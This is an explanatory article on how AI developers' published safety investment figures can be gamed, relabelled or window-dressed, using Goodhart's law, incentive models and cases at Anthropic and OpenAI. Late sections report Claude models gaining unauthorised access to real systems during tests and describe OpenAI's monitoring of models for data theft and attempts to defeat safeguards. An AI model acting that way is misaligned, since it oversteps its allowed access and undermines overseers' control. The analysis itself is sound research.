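# Gaming and window-dressing of published AI safety investment metrics

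## What developers publish about safety investment and who acts on it

A safety investment metric is a published figure for the money, staff or computing power that an AI developer puts into safety work. Safety work is research and engineering intended to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It includes finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The most relevant developers are the few companies that train the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

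All such figures are input measures, which record the resources that go into safety work but not what the work achieves. People ask for them because outsiders can hardly observe results in AI safety, and because a company that spends almost nothing on a problem is probably not solving it. But a figure can go up while the work stays the same, and an outsider who sees only the figure cannot tell whether the work has changed.

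### Four kinds of figure

People can gauge a developer's safety effort by its spending, staff, compute (computing power) or research output. Research output is strictly a result, not an investment, but people who cannot see a developer's budget count its papers instead. These numbers mean little unless they are compared with a total, since fifty safety researchers are a quarter of a company of 200 but only 1% of a company of 5,000. The figure that circulates is therefore usually a share, and the developer reporting it decides what to count as safety and what total to divide it by.

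A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are researchers. Fifty of the researchers work on safety full time. Another 100 employees, none of them researchers, do trust and safety, the product work against abuse, fraud and harmful content that a large online service usually needs to operate. The company's safety share depends on which staff are counted and which total they are divided by. The 50 safety researchers make up 5% of the workforce, or 15% if the trust and safety staff are added. As a share of researchers alone, the 50 make up 12.5%. A careless analyst who divides all 150 by the 400 researchers gets 37.5%, which is an error because the numerator includes 100 people who are not in the denominator. The company could defend any of the other three figures if it printed the definition next to the number.

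At the end of 2026, real figures are sparse, and those on money show total spending but not how much went to safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), which drew on a draft of the IPO prospectus, reports that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites the later public filing, which lists compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 alone. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no sum, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

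The large developers do not publish how many of their staff work on safety. They declined to answer when a Bloomberg columnist asked, and her column, carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, relies on an outside estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives a headcount of about 5,300 from Anthropic's public filing, but that figure covers all staff.

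Compute is the exception, because Anthropic has published a figure for it. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes three measurements for the whole industry, one of which is the allocation of compute. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to the Reuters reporter Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic chose what to count. The numerator was work such as alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The denominator was AI R&D compute, the computing power a developer uses for research and training as opposed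 to serving customers. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the reported share. Another developer could just as honestly count the same compute as safety work or split it evenly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method across companies.

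No other large developer appears to have published a comparable share. In November 2026, OpenAI released a series of internal perplexity measurements, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the series tracks how capable OpenAI's models have become and doesn't show how much the company invests in safety.

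The best-known figure on research output covers the whole AI field rather than any one company. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. Anyone can count papers, but the count is an imperfect measure of a single developer because the developer chooses which work to release and whoever does the counting decides which papers qualify as safety research.

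### Who acts on the figures

Recruits and employees have an obvious interest in published safety investment metrics. Researchers who worried about safe development left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Five years later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post that the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary quoted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". People like these might well choose an employer by its safety share, but it is unclear whether anyone has, since both men's reported complaints concern conduct and pressure rather than a percentage.

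Investors may not welcome a large safety share, because it is also a cost. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told them in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns are unclear. Some investors will want less safety research for that reason, but others will want more. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" bears on whether the AI companies can keep growing. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School describes a company that asks investors to fund a race while it admits that capability could outpace safety. After a close reading of the public filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real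 sacrifices for safety, so as to look like a normal company. This is one commentator's interpretation, but if he is right, developers have some reason to understate their safety effort to investors, and misleading figures could be too low as well as too high.

Makers of safety ratings depend on what developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index based on public documents and a voluntary questionnaire. A grader relying on these sources can reward a developer for disclosing a figure but cannot check how the developer arrived at it.

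Legislators could do more with a published investment figure than any of these groups, because they can attach a penalty to it. So far they have shown more interest in risks and incidents than in budgets.

### The call for one third

The idea of an industry-wide target for safety's share of spending comes mostly from one sentence by Bengio and colleagues. They asked large technology firms and public research funders to devote a third or more of their AI R&D spending to safety and ethical use. The request was already in the first version of their paper, which The Decoder covered in 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. They explained the figure only briefly, saying it would be comparable to what the same organisations spend on making AI systems more capable. "Comparable" is a loose description, because if safety received one third and capabilities research received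 the rest, capabilities would still get twice as much as safety.

The paper lists a broad range of work that may count towards the one-third target: oversight of models, robustness in unfamiliar situations, interpretability, bias mitigation, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for assessing societal risk, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. A company that already funds work on bias and cyber defence could get some way towards the target by adding up existing budgets. The paper proposes a direction for research rather than an accounting rule, so its broad wording is hardly a fault, but the same wording would be a fault in a statute.

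Academics took up the paper, and the Scopus database lists 232 citations of Bengio and colleagues. No large developer appears to have adopted its 33% target, and because none publishes its safety spending, outsiders cannot work out how far they are from it. Anthropic's 6% is not comparable with the target, because it is a share of compute in a single week and the target is a share of a budget. Some safety research also depends more on experts' time than on chips, as Anthropic pointed out when it published its number. Based on the published figures, the company could be spending well over 6% of its research money on safety, or less than 6%.

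### What the law asks for

The European Union has the nearest thing to an official rule on safety resources. Its AI Act places obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is what the European Commission calls a "voluntary tool" for showing compliance with them. Independent experts drafted the part of the Code that covers safety resources, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Companies that sign it commit to allocating resources to the people who manage systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, computing power and access to information, and makes the company's management bodies responsible for overseeing the allocation.

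The Code requires resources "appropriate" to the risks, which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing them, but it sets no amount or share. What counts as appropriate therefore depends largely on how large the risks are and how much risk is tolerable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, although they must set it in advance. A provider could one day cite a rising compute share as evidence that its resources are appropriate, which would give the figure some legal use, but there is no public sign that any provider has tried.

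In the United States, most information about research inside AI companies becomes public only if the companies choose to disclose it, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the think tank Institute for Progress. The bills they describe would require disclosures about risks and incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, a developer would have to publish a safety framework, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The government could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. None of these provisions depends on how much a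 developer spends on safety.

No known law at the end of 2026 rewards or penalises a developer for a particular safety share. US securities law punishes materially false statements to investors, so a false share in a prospectus would be legally risky whether it was high or low, but the law does not penalise a low share as such. A developer that inflates its share today could gain reputation, recruits and perhaps a better grade, but not a permit or relief from a fine. Gaming for a legal reward is therefore still a forecast, though existing proposals make it plausible. Fist and colleagues propose that once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, government should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. Others propose a safety compute floor, which would require a developer to use at least a set share of its compute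 for safety research. Under either policy, someone would have to decide what counts as safety, and money would depend on that decision.

### Gaming, window-dressing and relabelling

Gaming means raising a reported figure without increasing the safety work it represents. For example, a safety team could leave a finished experiment running on the company's chips until the end of the week in which compute use is measured, which would raise the safety share of compute without producing new findings.

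Relabelling means counting existing or unrelated work as safety work without changing the work. If a company renames the forty people who remove spam accounts the "platform safety" group, its next safety headcount rises by forty. This is a form of gaming when the company does it to raise the headcount, but it can also happen innocently, in a reorganisation unrelated to any published number.

In window-dressing, the figure is true, but the developer chooses the timing, wording or presentation to give too good an impression. For example, it might report the share from a quiet week between two large training runs and let readers assume that week was typical. These examples are all invented, and there is little public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately done any of these things. The one documented counting rule, Anthropic's treatment of compute with two purposes, lowers the company's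 own figure.

### Four explanations of a misleading figure

Suppose a published figure does turn out to give a false picture. Deliberate gaming is one explanation, and it needs the most proof.

Often the parties disagree about what safety work is. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the Bloomberg columnist that the outside estimate of their safety staff was too low, and Anthropic added that safety was embedded across its key teams, "not siloed into one function". That may be sincere, but a company with few safety staff would also want people to believe it. Showing that such a disagreement is honest would require two written definitions that produce different results when applied to the same records, and some sign that each side held its definition before it knew the result. The companies gave the columnist no alternative number, so nobody can run this test on them yet.

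Vague wording needs less investigation because the text itself is the evidence. If careful readers take different meanings from it, the wording is at fault. Journalists can also blur a developer's figures after publication. Anthropic had reported that safety work used about 6% of all its AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute behind research that AI agents carried out. Ghaffary merged these shares of different totals into a range, 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", and described the safety work as "safety monitoring". Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* uses the same range and phrase. A reader of either article could think that the total includes the chips that serve customers, and that the safety share goes to monitoring models rather than to research.

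Showing that a company broke a promise requires a pledge with an amount and a date, such as OpenAI's promise in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, and a record of the money or compute that the company actually handed over or used. A shortfall shows that the company did not keep its word, but not that it never meant to, because a company can make a pledge in good faith and fail to meet it when budgets tighten or the pledge's sponsors leave.

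To prove deliberate gaming, one has to show that the published figure changed while the underlying work did not, and that someone intended this. Showing the mismatch requires the underlying records, such as job logs or staff lists from before and after a change of category. Showing intent requires an internal message, a witness, or a change in the counting rules that has no other plausible purpose. Outsiders rarely get this evidence, and those who do may not be free to publish it. In a related case, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative because it might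 help other developers move faster. A company could well object to publishing records of how it divides its compute for the same reason. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor its published measurements, which would at least bring outsiders closer to the records.

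## Why a measure gets worse once rewards depend on it

A developer has little reason to distort its safety share if nobody acts on it. If recruits, graders or regulators reward a high share, the developer gains from raising it in the cheapest way, which may not be to do more safety research. Economists and social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s, and later theorists worked out when it is severe or mild.

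### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. The economist Charles Goodhart called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper that first appeared in 1975. The paper contains what is now called Goodhart's law, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

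A later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is better known and blunter. Goodhart described only a tendency, and he was writing about patterns that had already been observed. For AI, the equivalent pattern would be that developers with higher safety shares do more safety work. Nobody has observed this, because only one large developer appears to have published a share. Readers of the figure are therefore assuming a link between the share and safety work, and rewards could weaken that link before anyone has checked that it exists.

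The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law by studying social programmes. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Both effects appeared in a teaching experiment in Texarkana. The pay of outside contractors depended on how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became a poor guide to what the pupils knew, and the pupils spent lessons on answers instead of the subject.

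Campbell's worry that a measure will distort the process it monitors matters for safety research because some of that research uses little compute. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception adds almost nothing to the share of compute that a developer reports spending on safety. A developer that wanted a higher share might steer that researcher towards large experiments, and the compute it reported would still be accurate.

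### Four variants of the problem

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used in its place when someone optimises for the measure. This definition covers even a reader who picks the developer with the highest number. A narrower definition suits published investment figures, in which the link between a measure and what it stands for weakens once people are rewarded for raising the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

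The regressional variant comes from ordinary error. A published share is the true share plus an error, which might depend on the week the developer sampled or on how it treated work with two purposes. Anyone who selects the highest published shares therefore also selects large errors. If true shares and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a developer that reports 6 points above the average will have a true share only 3 points above it on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems of AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since a reader can use Bayes' rule to discount a high number.

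Discounting works less well if very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, in a sense the paper defines mathematically, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. In a large population of developers, this could happen if a few of them counted whole trust and safety departments as safety research. There are too few real developers to form much of a statistical tail, but one very broad definition would be enough to rank the wrong developer first.

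In the extremal variant, the measure works within the range where people have observed it but fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Raising Anthropic's share from about 6% to 8% would probably allow more experiments of the kind its researchers already run. At 40%, the researchers might run out of good experiments and use the remaining chips for repeats. No large developer has published data from near that level, so outsiders can only guess where extra compute would stop being useful.

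In the causal variant, an outsider's own intervention breaks the link. Suppose shares have been high at developers whose safety teams had many promising experiments waiting for chips. A regulator notices that high shares go with good research and orders every developer to reach 15%. All of them honestly give their safety teams the chips, but the share now depends on the order rather than on the number of promising experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that extreme interventions of this kind can be less effective than moderate ones.

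In the adversarial variant, someone with their own goals changes the measure through a cause that whoever offered the reward had overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. One overlooked cause of a safety share is how a developer classifies its work, so relabelling work as safety is a similar tactic.

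Only the adversarial variant involves gaming. The other three can make a share misleading even when everyone at the company is honest, so an outsider who finds that a share no longer tracks safety work has not yet shown that anyone gamed it.

### A small model of relabelling

How much of a rise in a reported figure is real depends on what real work and relabelling cost. In a simple model, a developer does an amount r of real safety work and relabels an amount m of other work as safety, but publishes only the total, r + m. Outsiders reward each reported unit with w, which could stand for easier recruitment, a better grade or some future legal benefit. The developer also places a value v on each unit of real safety work for its own reasons, for example because it fears an accident. Real work costs cr²/2 and relabelling costs dm²/2, so each further unit of either costs more than the one before.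 The developer's payoff is

w(r + m) + vr − cr²/2 − dm²/2.

The developer adds real work until another unit costs as much as it brings in. That unit costs cr and brings in w + v, so r = (w + v)/c. Another unit of relabelled work costs dm but brings in only w, because relabelling doesn't prevent accidents, so m = w/d.

With c = 4 and v = 2, the results are:

| Reward (w) | Cost of relabelling (d) | Real work (r) | Relabelled work (m) | Reported figure (r + m) |
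|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

When relabelling is easy (d = 1), the reward raises the reported figure by 1.25 and real work by 0.25, so a fifth of the rise is real. When relabelling is four times as hard (d = 4), the figure rises by 0.5, and half of that is real. In general, the real share of the rise is d/(c + d).

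That fraction does not include how much the developer values safety. A developer that cares a lot about safety does more real work than an indifferent one, but it relabels just as much if d is the same for both. Caring about safety would reduce relabelling only by raising d, for instance because staff would object to a misleading number or leak it.

Real work is 0.75 in both rows with a reward. Reporting rules that make relabelling harder therefore improve the figure's accuracy in this model, but they do not by themselves produce more safety work.

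The numbers are invented. Nobody has published estimates of c or d for an AI developer, although economists have measured relabelling among Chinese firms that claimed tax relief for research and development. The model also treats every unit of real work as equally useful, and it has no denominator for the developer to choose. Outsiders in the model keep giving the same reward even when they have good reason to suspect relabelling, whereas real ones might learn to discount the figure. Perhaps most importantly, the model gives real work and relabelling separate costs, so doing more of one never makes the other harder.

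### Tasks that compete for attention

A reward for one task can do harm when it draws effort away from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worth nothing.

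Under their assumptions, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The contractor can divide his hours between speed and care however he likes, and an hour of either is equally tiring. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he spends all his hours on speed and the job is worthless. With a fixed sum, he is indifferent between the two and willing to divide his hours as the homeowner asks.

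In AI safety, compute and headcount resemble the finishing date. Much of what outsiders want is closer to attention to detail, such as well-chosen research questions or a willingness to delay a release when a test goes badly. If managers have limited attention for safety, rewarding the compute share could draw their attention to it and away from this other work. But the reward could also help the other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding a measurable task is stronger when effort on it makes the other task easier, and extra chips may well make a good researcher's time more productive.

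The small model behaves similarly if relabelling makes real work harder, for example because safety researchers have to write the documents that justify the new labels. This subtracts krm from the payoff. With k = 1.5 and easy relabelling (d = 1), the developer relabels nothing until the reward reaches 1.2. Real work rises to 0.8 by that point and then falls. At a reward of 3 it is 0.29, less than the 0.5 the developer would do with no reward, while the reported figure has climbed to 2.86.

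Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions fit AI developers only in part. They assume a single employer who sets the terms of pay and knows how burdensome the work is for the worker. A developer answers to recruits, investors, graders and governments, none of whom sets the whole reward or knows the developer's costs. The advice to pay a fixed sum also assumes a worker who does some work willingly and doesn't mind how he divides it. If outsiders offered no reward for safety, a company racing its competitors would still favor capabilities work, because customers and investors already pay for it.

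Another of their results applies better here. An employer can encourage a task that is hard to measure by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. A government's power to suspend a dangerous deployment would work this way, since a developer has less to gain from rushing out a model that the government may then stop. Such a rule would work without a safety share, but someone would have to be able to recognise the danger.

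### Developers that differ in their ability to game

If every developer relabelled the same known amount, every figure would be too high, but the ranking would be correct and readers could subtract the excess. When some developers can relabel more easily than others, the ranking can be wrong too. In the small model, two developers that each do 0.75 units of real work report 1.75 and 1.00 if relabelling is easy for the first and hard for the second, so ranking them by the reported figure ranks them by how easily they relabel.

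*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a general model of this situation. Each person in the model has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can exceed it. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Additional observers can also make the information worse for existing ones. For example, recruits might learn less from a safety share once investors or regulators also start using it.

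One remedy is to give the figure less weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik consider someone who must decide how much weight to give a reported figure when estimating what it would have been without gaming. The more weight it gets, the more people game it. In their numerical example, natural actions and gaming ability have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A naive reader gives the figure a weight of 1, while a reader who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data ends up at about 0.68, where no further adjustment seems to help.

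That reader can do better by committing to a lower weight of about 0.59. A small cut below 0.68 makes the reader slightly worse at using the data, but it also reduces gaming, and near 0.68 the gain from better data outweighs the loss. By their formula, the average squared error falls by about 9%, from 0.318 to 0.289. Even if the reader corrects for the average amount of gaming, the naive weight of 1 gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the figure altogether.

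The commitment is hard to keep. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for their data would be about 0.74, so the reader is always tempted to raise it. An organisation that grades developers could publish its weights in advance and stick to them, but thousands of separate recruits and investors can't. Frankel and Kartik expect competing users of the same data to drift back towards the less accurate outcome.

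Frankel and Kartik also assume that the reader knows how widely gaming ability varies, which nobody could estimate from one published share. In their model, the reader wants only an accurate estimate and all manipulation is waste. But many people who want developers to publish safety figures also hope the attention will lead to more safety work. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their advice to give a figure less weight could reverse for someone who also wants to encourage more of what it measures, because less weight weakens the incentive to raise the figure honestly.

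### When a reward produces real work

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) argue that not every response to a reward is gaming. A student who expects a test may cheat, but may also study. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an evaluator who sees only the scores can choose a scoring rule that leads people to put in the right kind of effort.

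In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating or copying therefore raises a single score faster than studying does. But matching the effect of an hour of studying on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the teacher can weight the scores to make studying the student's best choice. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points instead of 3, the student could match the hour of studying in 48 minutes. No grading scheme in which better scores earn better grades would then get the student to study.

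A grader could try the same thing with a developer's staff share and compute share, but the second figure helps only if the easy ways to inflate it differ from the easy ways to inflate the first. Hiring a safety researcher who runs experiments raises both figures. Renaming a product team raises only the staff share, and reclassifying some training runs raises only the compute share. If real work adds 2 to each figure and either trick adds 3 to one of them, the real hire raises a balanced score more. But a developer could also move a whole product department, with its people and chips, under the safety heading. If that added 3 to both figures for the same effort, real work would raise the score less under any weighting of the two.

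This is hard to apply to AI developers because Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each figure, and secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing this. They also assume that people always want a higher score and can move effort freely from one activity to another. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes several of these assumptions. People in its model want to pass a test with reasonably high probability, face more varied costs, and may not fully understand the test or how their actions affect it. This fits a developer that has to meet a legal minimum better than one trying to top a ranking.

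These results are theoretical and don't come from measurements of AI developers, but they show why evidence of gaming cannot settle whether publication was a mistake. When relabelling is easy in the small model, four fifths of the rise in the reported figure is false, yet the developer still does 50% more safety work than it would have done without the reward. Someone who cares only about the amount of real work should prefer that outcome to no published figure. Selection can also help. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that choosing high values of a noisy measure still raises the expected value of the goal.

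The strongest reply is that people also act on the false part of the figure. An official who took the reported 1.75 at face value would think safety work had grown to three and a half times its old level, when it had grown by half. If the official then dropped a testing requirement, the public could end up less safe than if the developer had published nothing. As in the version of the model with competing tasks, a reward large enough to pull researchers away from their work could also leave less real safety work than before.

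To judge whether publication did harm, a critic would need to know how much real safety work the developer did before and after the reward, and which other protections outsiders gave up because they trusted the number. A record of relabelling contains neither piece of information, and in Anthropic's case there is not even an earlier value of the reported number for comparison.

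## Counting product, security and moderation work as safety

Relabelling is easy when nobody has agreed where safety work ends. A large AI company employs many people who protect its users, data and servers, and it could describe nearly all of them as working on safety without lying outright. Whether a safety investment metric should count them depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader worried about catastrophe wants to know what the developer does to prevent one, and how much of that goes beyond what it needs to run a profitable service.

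### How the boundary widens

The narrowest definition of safety work covers research on alignment and on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A company would pay for some of this research anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions. It has much less commercial reason to study whether a future model might deceive its testers.

Content moderation is an easy first addition to a safety total. Moderators and automated filters protect users and bystanders by blocking harassment, incitement and similar material. Any company with a popular chatbot needs this work to keep its business customers and obey the law. The work is still technically relevant to catastrophic risk, since a filter for hate speech can use much of the same technology as a filter for questions about nerve agents.

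Child protection prevents grave harm to individual children, and leaving it out of a figure on catastrophic risk does not make it less important. But a company that includes it in that figure is taking credit for work that criminal law largely requires.

Fraud teams stop people from cheating the company with stolen cards and fake accounts, and stop users from cheating others with a model's help. The company prevents the first kind of fraud to protect itself, and it has legal and reputational reasons to prevent the second. Announcements can group this work with efforts to prevent far more dangerous misuse. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse ranging from nuclear weapons development to financial fraud. The summary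 gives no breakdown of the 32 by type of misuse.

Privacy work keeps customers' data from leaking, as data protection law and customers' contracts require. It has little to do with catastrophic risk, except where the same access controls also protect the models.

Reliability work keeps the service running, and a company that sells access to a model loses money whenever the service fails. Such work usually has even less to do with catastrophe, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training runs that accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company traced the accident to misconfigured infrastructure and found other problems in code that had become messy over time. Tidying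 that code would have reduced an alignment risk, regardless of the engineer's job title.

Information security is the hardest category to classify. It protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without any safeguards. Every developer would guard its weights to some extent because they are valuable trade secrets. Keeping out a large state's intelligence service costs much more, and a company that cared only about profit might not go that far. Part of a security budget is therefore an ordinary business cost and part is extra protection against catastrophe, but the company's accounts are unlikely to separate the two.

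To illustrate how much these choices matter, suppose the imaginary company with 1,000 employees, 50 safety researchers and 100 trust and safety staff also has 20 people working on privacy, 80 on reliability and 50 on information security.

| Work added to the count | Staff added | Total counted as safety | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and catastrophic risk research | 50 | 50 | 5% |
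| Content moderation | 60 | 110 | 11% |
| Child protection | 10 | 120 | 12% |
| Fraud | 30 | 150 | 15% |
| Privacy | 20 | 170 | 17% |
| Reliability | 80 | 250 | 25% |
| Information security | 50 | 300 | 30% |

The company's safety share rises from 5% to 30% even though nobody has joined or changed jobs. Someone could defend each step on its own, because each new group does some work similar to the previous group's.

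Safety's share of compute can similarly grow if the developer counts the compute used for monitoring, meaning software that watches what its models do and stops them when they do something dangerous. Monitoring can reduce serious risks, but most of its compute use recurs every time a model runs, and it doesn't necessarily teach anyone anything new about making models safe.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

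In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. According to Anthropic, it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Every team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic described the effort on 31 August, in a post about incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

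The company did not call the 150 engineers safety researchers or add them to a published safety headcount. It also did not say how many of them worked on each of the three subjects, how long they stayed, or how many researchers moved.

If all 150 people stayed for three months, they contributed about 37 person-years of work, a quarter of what 150 permanent staff would contribute in a year. Some of those hours also went to privacy and reliability. Adding all 150 to Anthropic's safety staff would therefore overstate its size. It would raise the company's safety share by almost 3 percentage points, measured against the roughly 5,300 employees in its public filing.

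At least one news report made part of this mistake. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said that Anthropic "is seconding 150 product engineers to focus primarily on security". This made the move sound new, although most teams had met their exit criteria weeks earlier. The article also left out reliability and privacy. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly reported that the engineers had moved temporarily, during an earlier push. A careful reader could understand Anthropic's wording, so ITPro's error is not evidence of window-dressing.

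The engineers' work changed and the company gave up new product features for it, so the reassignment was not relabelling. It is unclear how much of the new work reduced catastrophic risk. Anthropic lists among the results a cut in the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This makes it harder both to steal a dangerous model and to leak a customer's files, so timesheets could not divide the hours between the two purposes.

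Anthropic's stated reasons for the push were mixed in the same way. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that older methods of controlling access were no longer enough. A company indifferent to catastrophe would also want to prevent such a theft. It might have been slower to stop most product development to do so, though this is speculation.

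Even a perfect count of the hours would be little help in judging whether they were spent on the right work. Anthropic acknowledges that the push missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The incidents it reported in July happened in an outside organisation's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

### OpenAI's monitoring cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, contains a percentage that is even easier to misread. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting the model. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, involves both, because the model attempts a task and the training process then adjusts it according to the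 result.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

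OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and whenever Astra, which it had not yet released, runs with tools. The company added that the cost varies substantially by type of work.

OpenAI's 20% figure estimates how much compute monitoring adds to the inference it covers, not how much of the company's total compute goes to safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors. Without that share, nobody can convert the estimate into a share of the company's compute. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute before it added monitoring. If it now monitors 10 of those units, monitoring adds 2 more, or about 2% of the new total. If it monitors 40, monitoring adds 8, or about 7%. Even if all 100 units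 were monitored inference, monitoring would add 20 units, which is less than 17% of the new total of 120.

The statement that "OpenAI spends 20% of its compute on safety" would therefore be false whatever the missing share is. It would also sound familiar, because in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research. The pledge and the monitoring estimate are shares of different totals and cover different work.

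Including monitoring in a safety investment metric can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. If OpenAI doubled the amount of risky work it monitors, its monitoring costs would double, and its reported "safety" spending would rise because it was taking more risks. If its engineers built an equally effective detector that used half the compute, reported spending would fall while protection stayed the same. A developer that uses 6% of its research compute for safety research could report about 8% by counting monitoring that uses another 2%, without doing any more research.

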